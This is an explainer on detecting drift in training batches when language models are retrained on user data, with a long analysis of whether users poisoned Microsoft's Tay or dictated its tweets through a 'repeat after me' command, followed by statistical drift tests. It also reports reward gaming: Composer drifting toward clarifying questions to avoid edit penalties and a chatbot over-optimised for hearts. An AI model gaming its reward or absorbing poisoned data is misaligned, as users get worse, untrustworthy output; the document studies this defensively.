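# Detecting training-data drift when models are retrained on live user data, with Microsoft's Tay as a worked example

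## How models are retrained on user data, and what drift means

A language model produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what should come next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the predictions fit a large body of examples. Developers usually fix the weights before release and bring out a new model some months later. Some, however, keep training the model after release, using new examples from its users. Such a model can get worse even if its code stays the same, because different people have begun writing to it or because users have begun rating it differently. The most often cited case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew within a day of its launch in March 2016, although Microsoft never published how Tay learned.

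The retraining batch is the new user data that a developer is about to train on. The reference data is the data it is compared with, usually a sample of the model's original training data. Training-data drift is a difference between their distributions, meaning how often each kind of example occurs. Developers look for drift by comparing the batch with the reference data before training, while they can still leave the batch out.

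### The retraining loop

A developer deploys a model. Users write to it, and some of them rate, accept or ignore what it produces. The developer collects these messages and responses into a batch, uses the batch to adjust the model's weights, and replaces the old version with the new one. Collection then starts again.

Anysphere, the company behind the code editor Cursor, has described two such loops in its own products. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain et al., 2025) covers Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Tab is trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to raise a score called the reward. In a simplified example, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance that a suggestion is accepted, the average reward for showing it is 0.75p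 − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. Training therefore pushes the model to show a suggestion only when that chance is above 25%. The team needed 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out each version and gather the data for the next step.

The second loop, which Anysphere described in March 2026, retrains Composer, a model that carries out longer coding tasks. According to *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, each cycle takes about five hours. The team collects billions of tokens (words or fragments of words) from live use, converts users' reactions into rewards, updates all the weights, and tests the new version before deploying it. In this account, the check comes after the update, whereas a training gate would hold the batch before the update.

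Not all retraining happens in batches. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that updates the model each time a user replies, and a version that learns offline from logged conversations. Updating after each message leaves no finished batch to inspect, so any check has to run on a moving window of recent messages. The research system in *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) falls between the two approaches. It trains continuously while it serves users, but passes new weights to the live model only at set points.

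A system can also save what users write and later add it to the model's input, without any training or change to the weights. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, note that edits held in an external memory are easy to update and revert, but slow down answers and depend on good indexing. An operator can delete a harmful entry from the memory, but usually has to go back to an earlier version of the model if the harm is in the weights. A user may not be able to tell whether a chatbot that repeats an insult learned it in training or retrieved it.

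### What a model learns from its users

The simplest way to use user data is to train the model to imitate it. This raises the probability of the logged words, whatever their quality. As a check on their own method, Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to reproduce the assistant replies in WildFeedback, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The model's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how often a judge prefers a model's answers, fell from 37.9 to 18.9. Some of the logged replies came from older and weaker models, and imitating them lowered the newer model's performance towards theirs.

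Ratings carry less information per record, and few users give them. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used heart-shaped "Love" reactions to messages from Meta's AI chatbot. They trained a second model to predict whether a reply would earn a heart, and used its predictions as part of the chatbot's reward signal. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received a heart, so a million messages yield about a thousand hearts, and a few hundred organised users could supply a large share of them. Even without organised users, the people who give ratings are not typical users. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT* (the name of a training method, unrelated to drift in data), say that 1–3% of users are willing to give explicit feedback and that those who do often hold extreme opinions.

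Follow-up messages are far more plentiful. A user who repeats a question was probably dissatisfied with the first answer, and a user who writes that the model should have checked the file first has also explained what to do differently. The method of Kleine Buening and colleagues uses such messages without any separate rating. The model first produces a reply. Once the user has responded, the same model scores each token of its old reply again, this time with the user's response in view:

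A = log [ P(token, given the conversation and the follow-up) / P(token, given the conversation alone) ]

Both probabilities also depend on the earlier tokens of the reply. Training raises a token's probability if A is positive and lowers it if A is negative, meaning that the follow-up has made the token look like a mistake. In one example, a user asks for a yes or a no, receives a full sentence, and complains, so the superfluous words receive negative values. Training on 14,000 logged conversations raised the AlpacaEval 2.0 score of the larger model, Qwen3-8B, from 49.3 to 51.9. This is a research result on modest models, but any chatbot company already has this kind of data in its logs.

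### The types of shift

Each record in a batch can be written as a pair. The input is x, and y is the response or rating that goes with it. Where y is a rating, x has to include the reply that the user rated, since one question can draw both good and bad replies. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of each pair, and it can be split in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

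P(x) is how often each input occurs, and P(y | x) is how often a given response or rating goes with that input. The types of shift differ in which factor changes.

In an input shift, P(x) changes but P(y | x) does not. Suppose a chatbot popular with programmers catches on among people who want small talk. The batch fills with different messages, but each kind of reply gets the same ratings as before. Statisticians call this covariate shift, though not all of them require P(y | x) to stay fixed. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) reserves the term "pure covariate drift" for cases where it does.

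In a concept shift, P(y | x) changes while P(x) stays the same. Kleine Buening and colleagues created one with a simulated user who wanted concise, casual summaries for 250 interactions and then wanted the opposite. The task was the same, but different answers now counted as good. The model soon reversed what it had learned. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) describes concept shift as perhaps the hardest shift to adapt to, because P(y | x) is what a supervised model is trained to estimate.

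When the mix of labels changes, P(y) changes while P(x | y) does not. Developers sometimes cause this deliberately. Han and colleagues raised the share of replies with a heart from about 0.1% in live traffic to 10% in the training set for their rating predictor, because a model learns little from such a rare event. If they sampled at random from the replies with a heart and from those without, each group was still typical of its kind, and only P(y) changed.

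In a hypothetical example, four in five messages in a chatbot's reference data are coding questions and the rest are small talk.

| Batch | Coding questions among all messages | Thumbs up for coding replies | Thumbs up for small talk | Thumbs up overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference data | 80% | 60% | 90% | 66% |
| Input shift: small talk grows to half of all messages | 50% | 60% | 90% | 75% |
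| Concept shift: programmers become harder to please | 80% | 30% | 90% | 42% |
| Change in the mix of labels: the developer keeps every thumbs down but only a quarter of the thumbs up | 87% | 27% | 69% | 33% |

The overall approval rate rises from 66% to 75% under the input shift, although nobody has changed their mind about anything. A dashboard that tracked only that rate would show an improvement. Approval of coding replies is also ambiguous, because it falls by about half both when programmers turn against the chatbot and when the developer changes the sampling rule. P(x | y) distinguishes the two cases. Coding makes up 73% of the thumbs up both in the reference data and after the sampling change, but only 57% after the programmers change their minds.

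Real batches often mix these types, and researchers don't agree on the terms. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) uses "concept drift" for any change in P(x, y), while Yang and colleagues use it only for a change in P(y | x). The narrower usage distinguishes a change in the audience from a change in the audience's judgement, and the two call for different responses.

### Drift in the data and change in behaviour

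Much of the research on drift starts with a deployed model whose environment has changed. The largest family of detection methods that Lu and colleagues review tracks a classifier's error rate and raises an alarm when that rate changes significantly. Yang and colleagues give a simple example from language models. Asked which team Lionel Messi plays for, a model trained before 2023 may name Paris Saint-Germain instead of Inter Miami, because its weights have not changed since he moved. Retraining on fresh data is a natural remedy for that problem, but in training-data drift, the retraining itself can damage the model.

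A change in a model's behaviour is separate from drift in its training data. Developers measure it by testing two versions of the model and comparing the results. Comparing batches of training data can at best give an early indication of a change in behaviour, and it can miss a real change or suggest one that hasn't happened.

Drift is often harmless. Lu and colleagues point out that a change in P(x) alone does not move the correct decision boundary. A trained model may still lose skills that the new batch no longer exercises, but experiments by Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that the effect can be small. WildFeedback consists of about 3% of the WildChat collection, selected because users complain, correct or ask for revisions. Training Qwen3-8B on a random WildChat sample of the same size, a very different mixture, still raised its AlpacaEval score to 50.7 and lowered its score on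 a test of mathematics and coding by 0.6 points. When a user's next message was unrelated to the previous reply, such as a multiplication problem after a request for an email, the training signal was close to zero.

A model's behaviour can also worsen with no visible drift. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and a reply that asked a clarifying question contained no edits to penalise. Training therefore favoured questions over risky edits, and the rate of editing fell steeply until the team noticed and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues trace the fault to the reward function; the programmers' behaviour need not have changed. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live test, the version with the highest weight received 28% more hearts than the version with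 none, but it scored lower on helpfulness and safety. Pushed too far, this kind of training produced replies that ended with "Bye! Sending Love!". Comparing user data before training would not have distinguished the three versions, a limit that is also relevant to OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025.

Data poisoning, the deliberate placing of data in a training set to change what a model learns, is only one cause of drift. A school holiday, a launch in a new country or a redesigned rating button can each change a batch of data more than a small group of attackers could. Data can also be harmful without an attacker. Han and colleagues found that users seldom give hearts to refusals, even appropriate ones, so their predictor sometimes marked down valid refusals. Filtering the data helped only marginally, and they relied on a separate safety score to counteract the bias. Detecting drift does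 not show who or what caused it. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their method, which cannot by itself tell a benign signal from an adversarial one.

### The feedback loop

The model itself is another cause of drift, because users respond to its outputs and those responses make up the next training batch. If θₜ denotes the weights of the version in service and Bₜ the batch collected while it runs, then Bₜ depends on both the users and θₜ, and the next weights, θₜ₊₁, depend on Bₜ. This circular dependence is called a feedback loop.

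Developers often want each deployed model to influence the data used to train the next one. Jain explains that the formula used to train Tab holds only for suggestions from the version being trained, so the team has to deploy each new version to get its next data. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) also presents redeployment as an advantage, because a better model collects better data for the next round.

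The same mechanism produces drift that no user intended. The Tab model that Anysphere released in September 2025 made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with an acceptance rate 28% higher. On the same volume of work, that means almost the same number of accepted suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and noticeably fewer rejected ones. The next batch therefore had a different mix of labels even if every programmer behaved as before. The team had aimed for this change. In the Composer case, the feedback loop made the problem harder to correct, because a model that edits less also collects fewer reactions to its edits. Jackson and colleagues argue that live users are harder to fool than a simulation, because people trying to get work done will complain. That is plausible for broken code, but users have little reason to complain about a polite clarifying question, and the team found the Composer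 problem through its own monitoring.

Because of this loop, a difference between a new batch and the original training data may reflect the users, the model or both. Comparing only the opening messages of conversations partly avoids this problem, because users write them before seeing any reply. The model still has some influence on these messages, because people learn what a chatbot is good for and ask accordingly.

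## What happened to Tay, and whether it learned from its users

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft's research division and its Bing search team released Tay, a chatbot that imitated how a 19-year-old American might write online. People could talk to it on Twitter and on the messaging services Kik and GroupMe. Microsoft described it as an experiment in "conversational understanding" for Americans aged 18 to 24. By that night Tay had posted racist, antisemitic and sexist tweets, and Microsoft took it offline. Many writers have used the case as an example of users corrupting a model through its training data, but the published evidence does not show whether Microsoft trained Tay on its users' messages.

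### From launch to withdrawal

Microsoft said on Tay's website that the bot's language came from anonymised public data and from combining AI with material from editorial staff, including improvisational comedians (reproduced in OnMSFT's *Microsoft Research and Bing release Tay.ai*). In a copy of the same page on the product-sharing site Product Hunt, Microsoft also promised that "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", making the experience more personal for the user. Microsoft added that it might build a simple profile of each user and keep anonymised conversations for up to a year to improve the service. Fortune (2016) reported on launch day that Tay would record conversations to tailor its speech to particular people.

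Russell Thomas, a doctoral student in computational social science at George Mason University, reconstructed the first day from posts on Twitter and on 4chan, an anonymous message board. He found that the first thread about Tay on 4chan's politics board began at 11:00. For several hours the posters provoked Tay more or less at random and shared the replies that amused them. At about 16:50 a Twitter user discovered that Tay obeyed the command "repeat after me". At 16:55 someone posted instructions on 4chan and a demonstration that the command worked.

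Quartz's *Microsoft’s AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk* reported that Tay signed off shortly after midnight. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019) reported that it sent more than 96,000 tweets in the 16 hours between its first and last messages. Thomas does not give a time zone for his timeline, but if his times and Quartz's are in the same time zone, users had the command for about seven of those 16 hours.

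Microsoft deleted many of the offensive tweets and blocked some of the users who had provoked them. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised on Friday 25 March in *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016). He wrote that Microsoft would bring Tay back only when the company was confident it could better anticipate malicious intent.

Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online five days later, on 30 March, during a test. It posted a few tweets about drugs and then got stuck in a loop. Several times a second it sent the same message, "You are too fast, please take a rest". Its more than 200,000 followers saw the flood in their feeds, since each tweet mentioned Tay's own account. Microsoft took Tay offline again and made the account private. In December 2016 it released a different chatbot, Zo.

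### Microsoft's explanations

Microsoft gave the press more than one explanation in the days after the launch. In an emailed statement that Snopes (2016) printed, it called Tay "a machine learning project" and said that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". In another statement, which eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* dates to Thursday 24 March, a spokesperson blamed a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". The German broadcaster DW quoted the same explanation, which does not mention learning.

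In his apology the next day, Lee described "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had "exploited a vulnerability in Tay". He admitted "a critical oversight for this specific attack", but did not identify the vulnerability. His description fits a system that learned too readily from strangers and one with a leftover command equally well, and Microsoft has never published a technical account that would show which it was.

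### The claim that training data corrupted Tay

Journalists were already attributing the tweets to learning before Lee's apology appeared. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) opened with the claim that Twitter had corrupted "an innocent AI" in under 24 hours. Ingram (2016), in *Microsoft’s Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, called Tay an experiment in "real-time machine learning". Scholars adopted the same explanation. Neff and Nagy (2016) wrote in the abstract of *Talking to Bots* that Tay had learned from its interactions with Twitter users. The explanation was still current in July 2026, when the Israeli Institute for National Security Studies (INSS, 2026) put Tay first in a list of prominent real-world cases of data poisoning.

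The claim rests on three premises, and the evidence for them differs a good deal:

1. What users sent to Tay became abusive.
2. Tay took users' text into what it later said.
3. The worst tweets came from text that Tay had taken in this way.

### Whether users' messages became abusive

There is little doubt that users set out to provoke Tay. Thomas found 4chan threads in which people encouraged one another to do so, Microsoft complained of a coordinated effort, and the surviving Twitter threads contain the abuse.

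The size of this input shift is unknown because Microsoft never published counts of the messages Tay received. Outsiders could see public tweets, but not most direct messages or anything sent through Kik and GroupMe. Abuse also seems to have begun early in the day, so the late-afternoon shift, which took place within minutes, was mainly a change in the form of the messages. People who had been trying insults and leading questions now had a command that worked and instructions for using it.

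An input shift can make a chatbot's output worse even if the chatbot learns nothing. Let c be the share of messages that use the command. The share of Tay's tweets that are offensive is then

P(offensive) = c · P(offensive | command) + (1 − c) · P(offensive | other message)

Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of replies to the command are offensive, compared with 1% of all other replies. Before anyone uses the command, 1% of Tay's tweets are offensive. Once a fifth of all messages use it, the share rises to 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 1%, or 18.8%. Tay still responds to each kind of message in the same way, and only the mix of messages has changed. Someone who saw only the tweets could easily conclude that Tay was learning to be offensive.

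### Whether Tay reused what users wrote

Microsoft's statements are the most obvious evidence that Tay learned from its users, but they are ambiguous. Microsoft tied its promise that Tay would get smarter to personalisation, for which a stored profile of each user would be enough. Its statement that it kept conversations for up to a year to improve the service suggests that engineers would use them later, perhaps for a new version. The emailed statement comes closest to an admission, because in it Microsoft connected the inappropriate replies with learning while the bot was in use. However, it was written for the press and does not explain what changed inside the system when Tay learned.

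In MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft’s Offensive Chatbot*, Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, wrote that Microsoft had designed Tay to incorporate text from its interactions with users into both its personal replies and its tweets. He gave no source for this. He doubted that "learning" was the right word for a statistical process of "recording, slicing, and reassembling strings of words". If his description is right, one user's words could appear in a reply to another, as the premise requires, even if Microsoft never retrained anything.

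*ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the American research organisation MITRE, goes further. It lists the case as "Tay Poisoning", with 4chan users as the attackers, and divides the attack into four steps. First, the attackers reached Tay through Twitter messages. Second, they had a feedback loop to exploit, because Tay used its conversations as training data. Third, they used "repeat after me" to skew Tay's dataset towards racist and offensive language. Fourth, Tay learned to produce such language itself and repeated it unprompted to innocent users.

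MITRE classifies the third step as data poisoning, but its definition in *Poison Training Data* applies only when a model trains on the altered data. Software can repeat a message on command with a single rule, without any training or dataset. The command could have skewed Tay's data only if Tay stored the dictated words and used them again in later conversations.

Thomas at first believed this had happened. He wrote that the dictated words had entered Tay's language system, where they could be reused and remixed, and that further conversations had reinforced them. He then searched for later tweets containing dictated text, found none, and withdrew the claim in an update to the same post. As far as he could tell, Tay had repeated the words only in direct response to the command. His search covered public material, so it does not rule out reuse elsewhere. But MITRE's account depends on the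 claim Thomas withdrew, and MITRE gives no example to support it. Its references are two databases of AI incidents and vulnerabilities, Lee's apology, and a magazine article from the engineering association IEEE. MITRE also names Microsoft as the reporter of the incident, which may mean that Microsoft confirmed the details or only that it had published an apology.

The word "learned" has covered several different mechanisms in this dispute:

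| How a user's words could reach a tweet | Who could receive them | Does the model itself change? | Evidence in Tay's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay repeats a message on command | The user who gave the command, and anyone reading the public thread | No | Threads in which the command comes just before the tweet |
| Tay keeps a profile of each user | Mainly the same user | No | Microsoft's website |
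| Tay cuts up and recombines text from a shared store | Any user | No, only the store grows | Hammond's description |
| Microsoft retrains the model on conversations | Any user | Yes | MITRE's account, and possibly Microsoft's emailed statement |

Tay may have combined several of these mechanisms. It had some fixed replies. Thomas noticed that Tay gave a prepared answer about Gamergate, an online harassment campaign, which suggests that Microsoft wrote rules for topics where it expected trouble. The message about being too fast, which Tay repeated on 30 March, also reads like a fixed reply, and Tay may have been sending it in response to its own tweets.

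Speed alone doesn't rule out retraining within a single day. Composer's five-hour cycle would have fitted into Tay's sixteen hours online, and a system that only adds phrases to a store could do so immediately. However, Microsoft never mentioned a retraining schedule for Tay, and nobody has identified a point at which a new version replaced the old one.

### Where the worst tweets came from

The Verge searched through Tay's tweets and found that many of the nastiest had simply copied users. Quartz also found that people had sometimes ordered Tay to repeat slurs word for word, and thought it unclear how much the bot had learned.

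The blogger Davi Ottenheimer argued most forcefully that users had dictated Tay's offensive tweets, in flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016). In his reconstruction, a user wrote "repeat after me", Tay agreed to do its best, the user wrote something offensive, and Tay posted it. The user then shared a screenshot of only that post as Tay's own opinion. Ottenheimer concluded that users had exploited a backdoor and that the tweets had nothing to do with learning. He reported analysing tens of thousands of tweets and finding that the cause was "almost always dictation".

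He makes a good point about screenshots, because one that leaves out the preceding message cannot show whether Tay was copying. His figure is harder to assess, because he published what he called a small non-random sample, without counts or an explanation of how he had sorted the rest. Even if he was right, "almost always" could leave hundreds of exceptions among tens of thousands of tweets. He also wrote that The Verge had reached the same conclusion, but The Verge added that some of Tay's weirder remarks were unprompted.

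The best-known exception is a reply about the comedian Ricky Gervais. In the middle of a long and fairly ordinary conversation, a user asked whether Gervais was an atheist, and Tay answered, "ricky gervais learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Thomas found the thread in Google's cache and accepted that nobody had dictated the reply. According to reports at the time, Tay also told someone who asked whether the Holocaust had happened that it was made up, and this reply seems to be another exception.

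Such replies disprove the strongest version of the dictation theory, that every offensive tweet was an echo, but they do not prove that Tay learned them from its users that day. Thomas thought that the Gervais reply looked like an ordinary failure of automatic text generation, in which a program joins related words from a large body of text into a false statement. Hitler, totalitarianism and atheism often appear together in arguments on the internet, and Microsoft had built Tay from public data before any user wrote to it, so the association could have been there at launch. It could also have come from abusive messages that afternoon or from something earlier in the same conversation, and the reply alone is not enough to tell which.

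eWeek described a progression in which Tay began by parroting users and ended by generating offensive remarks of its own. If that was the order of events, it would be some evidence for learning, since a bot that absorbs abuse should get worse as the abuse accumulates. Thomas's timeline points the other way. On his reading, nearly six hours of provocation from 4chan had failed to poison Tay, and the worst trouble started after a single command became known. Neither account includes a count of offensive tweets by the hour, with dictated and undictated ones kept apart, and without that the order of events is a matter of impression.

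Thomas also argued that the command was too much like an order for a conversational system to have learned from chat. He said a programmer had probably written it as a rule, which Microsoft's quality checks should have removed before launch. In a follow-up post, *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), he traced the command to ALICE, a free chatbot built from hand-written rules that each pair a pattern in the user's message with a fixed response. He inferred that Tay used the ALICE rules or a similar set.

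Thomas's evidence doesn't fully support the claim in his title. When he typed "repeat after me" into a public version of ALICE, it answered with three dots. Under an older set of ALICE rules that he found online, the chatbot would respond to the same words by refusing to play word games. Both versions repeated the user's text only after the command "repeat this". Tay did repeat text after "repeat after me", so if Microsoft used ALICE at all, it must have used a version with a different rule. Thomas showed that chatbots with such commands had existed for years, which makes a leftover rule plausible. He had no access to Tay's code and acknowledged that he could be wrong. He did not deny that persistent trolling can poison a chatbot, but he argued that it had not caused the worst of Tay's tweets.

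The third premise is therefore true in the sense that many of the worst tweets consisted of users' own words, but Tay posted those words immediately, in the same exchange. The more important claim, that Tay stored text from one person's conversation and later used it in an offensive tweet to somebody else, is unproven because no published example traces a tweet to such text.

### What would settle the question

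Microsoft could answer most of this from its own records, if it still has them. A complete log would show the time, account and text of every message, and Tay's reply. The design documents would show whether each reply came from a rule, a stored phrase or a trained model. At the time, Hammond hoped that Tay would return and explain the source of each of its tweets.

An engineer with saved copies of Tay from the start and end of the day could test directly whether it learned from its users. The engineer would put the question about Gervais to both copies many times, because a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time. If the launch copy gave equally offensive answers equally often, the day's users had not taught them to it. If only the later copy gave offensive answers, the engineer could remove the abusive messages from whatever Tay had stored or trained on, rebuild the system,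 and ask again. A fall in offensive answers would be good evidence that those messages were the cause. Microsoft has released neither the logs nor the design, and it deleted so many of Tay's public tweets that outsiders can no longer reconstruct the full set.

Tay is therefore a well-documented case of a sudden shift in what users send to a chatbot. We can reasonably use it to study how soon comparing incoming messages with earlier data would have raised an alarm, as in the worked example below, though any retraining in that example is an assumption. The case is much weaker evidence of what a training gate can prevent. If Ottenheimer is mostly right, keeping the day's messages out of training would not have changed the dictated tweets. To stop those, Microsoft would have had to remove the command that let users dictate them or check Tay's replies before posting them.

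## Measuring the difference between two sets of text

To compare a retraining batch with its reference data, a developer first has to turn each text into numbers that a statistical test can use. A single measurement may be enough, such as a message's length or its score from a toxicity classifier. For a fuller comparison, the developer can use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a model produces to represent a text, and similar texts have similar embeddings.

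The developer then runs a two-sample test, which estimates the p-value, the probability that two random samples from a single source would differ at least as much as these two sets do. If the p-value falls below a significance level fixed in advance, usually 5%, the developer treats the difference as real. At that level, about one comparison in twenty produces a false alarm when nothing has changed. A test's power is its chance of detecting a real difference. Small samples reduce power, so a high p-value does not prove that the sets match.

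### Single measurements

Some properties are either present or absent. A message is in Spanish or it isn't, and it contains the phrase "repeat after me" or it doesn't. The two-proportion z-test compares the share of texts with such a property in the two sets:

z = (p₂ − p₁) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares in the reference data and the batch, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of texts, and p is the share in both sets combined. The denominator is the typical difference produced by chance alone. Suppose a toxicity classifier scores 10 of 1,000 reference messages and 30 of 1,000 batch messages above a cut-off. Then z is 3.2, well above the 1.96 that corresponds to the 5% level, and the p-value is about 0.14%.

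The formula treats every message as independent, which is rarely true of chat logs. If one user wrote twenty of the thirty toxic messages, z would still be 3.2, although the evidence of a wider change would be much weaker. Counting users instead of messages avoids this mistake but leaves a smaller sample.

A cut-off also discards information, since a toxicity score just above it counts the same as the highest possible score. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test (KS test) uses the whole range. For every value x, let F(x) be the share of texts that score x or less. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two curves:

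D = max over x of | F_reference(x) − F_batch(x) |

With 1,000 texts in each set, a gap of about 6 percentage points is significant at the 5% level in the KS test. If 40% of the reference messages and 55% of the new ones are shorter than 50 characters, the largest gap is at least 15 points, which the test will easily detect. The test is much weaker when the change affects only one end of the range. In the toxicity example, the largest gap is only about 2 points if the scores on each side of the cut-off are otherwise distributed as before, so the KS test would usually miss a tripling of toxic messages that the z-test detects. The KS test also requires values with a natural order, so it suits lengths and scores but not topics or languages.

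The population stability index (PSI) works for topics and languages too. The developer sorts the texts into bins and compares the share of the batch in each bin, bⱼ, with the share of the reference data, rⱼ:

PSI = Σ (bⱼ − rⱼ) · ln(bⱼ / rⱼ)

Banks use PSI to check whether new loan applicants resemble the customers whose records they used to build a scoring model. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) calls it the most widely used measure for that purpose. By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial one. These thresholds are conventions, and *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, sets the upper one at 0.2 instead.

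Fixed PSI thresholds don't account for the number of texts or bins. When nothing has changed, a rescaled PSI approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, so two random samples of 200 texts from the same source, sorted into ten bins, have a PSI of about 0.09 on average and exceed 0.1 about a third of the time. With 100,000 texts in each sample, the average falls to about 0.0002. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) gives a standard error for PSI, which analysts can use to test it formally instead of relying on a rule of thumb.

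Very large samples cause the opposite problem, making significance tests flag changes too small to matter. Du Pisanie and colleagues imagine a bank with 100,000 clients whose share of men moves from 50% to 50.5%. The KS test gives a p-value of 0.15%, although most practitioners would consider the change trivial. Their calculation treats the original 50% as exact. If both figures come from samples of 100,000, the z-test gives a p-value of 2.5%, which is still significant at the usual 5% level.

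As a remedy, du Pisanie and colleagues propose an effect size, which measures how large a difference is and not how certain it is that one exists. For a single share that moves from r to b, it is

effect size = | b − r | / √[ r(1 − r) ]

The formula does not include the number of texts. For several bins, they average the effect sizes, weighting each by its bin's share of the reference data, and suggest treating a result above 0.1 as a practical difference. The table below applies the measures to four hypothetical changes, including the shift from coding to small talk described earlier.

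| Change | z with 1,000 texts in each set | z with 100,000 texts in each set | PSI | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding questions fall from 80% to 50% | 14.1 | 141 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| One language falls from 5% to 0.1% | 7.0 | 70 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Toxic messages rise from 1% to 3% | 3.2 | 32 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| A share moves from 50% to 50.5% | 0.2 | 2.2 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

The language and toxicity rows have similar effect sizes, but PSI is almost nine times higher for language. PSI reacts strongly when a bin nearly empties, and becomes infinite when a bin is empty in only one of the two sets. By the usual rule, the tripling of toxic messages counts as no substantial change, and their share would have to pass 6% before PSI reached even 0.1. Banks had no reason to design the thresholds for rare text that can do disproportionate harm in training. A developer who cares about toxicity should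 decide directly how large a rise is acceptable, and use the z-test to check that an observed rise is more than noise.

### Many measurements at once

A developer usually tracks more than one property, partly because changes can cancel out. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a bank whose customers shift towards higher risk on one characteristic and lower risk on another. The average predicted risk barely changes, so an analyst who checks only the average concludes that the population is stable.

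Each extra test, however, adds another chance of a false alarm. If a developer runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level on a batch in which nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so each of the 20 tests uses a level of 0.25%. This keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 5%, however the measurements are related, but makes real shifts harder to detect. The rise in toxic messages from 1% to 3% is still detected with 20 tests, where z has to exceed 3.02 instead of 1.96, but not with 100, where the threshold is 3.48. It is therefore better to choose a short list of measurements before looking at the batch than to test everything that can be measured.

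Even a long list of measurements can miss a change in how properties combine. Suppose a tenth of the messages in both the reference data and the batch are abusive, and a fifth are about football. In the reference data, the abuse is spread evenly across topics, while in the batch all of it is about football. Both proportions are unchanged, but a model trained on the batch could learn to associate football with abuse. Developers also choose measurements for the changes they expect, and users may change in ways nobody predicted. Both problems are reasons to compare whole texts.

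### Maximum mean discrepancy

Two sets of embeddings form two clouds of points in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart the clouds are. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) developed MMD into a statistical test. If two distributions are identical, any function of a text has the same average under both. MMD is the largest difference in averages that any function from a chosen family of smooth functions can produce. For suitable families, it can be calculated by comparing pairs of texts.

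The comparison requires a kernel, a formula that gives the similarity of two embeddings. A common choice is

k(a, b) = exp( −‖a − b‖² / σ )

where ‖a − b‖ is the distance between the embeddings a and b. The kernel equals 1 when they are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The constant σ determines how quickly it falls, and analysts often base it on the median distance between points in the two sets. For m reference texts x and n batch texts y, the estimate is

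MMD² = [1 / m(m − 1)] Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1 / n(n − 1)] Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − [2 / mn] Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

The first two sums leave out the comparison of each text with itself. MMD² is the average similarity within the reference data, plus the average similarity within the batch, minus twice the average similarity between them. If the sets are alike, a text is about as similar to texts in the other set as to those in its own, so MMD² is close to zero. Suppose the averages are 0.30 within the reference data, 0.34 within the batch and 0.29 between them. Then MMD² is 0.30 + 0.34 − 2 × 0.29 = 0.06.

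To judge whether 0.06 is large, the developer can use a permutation test:

1. Put all the texts from both sets into one pool.
2. Shuffle the labels "reference" and "batch" at random, keeping the number of each.
3. Calculate MMD² again with the shuffled labels.
4. Repeat this, say, 1,000 times.

If the two sets came from the same source, the real labels should give a result similar to those from the shuffled labels. If only 3 of the 1,000 shuffles give 0.06 or more, the p-value is 4 in 1,001, or about 0.4%, because the calculation also counts the real arrangement. The method makes no assumption about how either set is distributed, but it does require the texts to be independent. If some users have written hundreds of messages, the developer should shuffle the labels by user, keeping each user's messages together.

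The choice of kernel affects what the test can detect. Gretton and colleagues mention a polynomial kernel that cannot distinguish two distributions with the same mean and variance, even if one has more extreme values. The exponential kernel above can in theory detect any difference, since its MMD is zero only if the distributions of embeddings are identical. In practice, a small contamination is still hard to find. If a share e of the batch is of a new kind and the rest is unchanged, MMD² is e² times the value for a batch made up entirely of the new kind, or 1/400 of that value when e is 5%.

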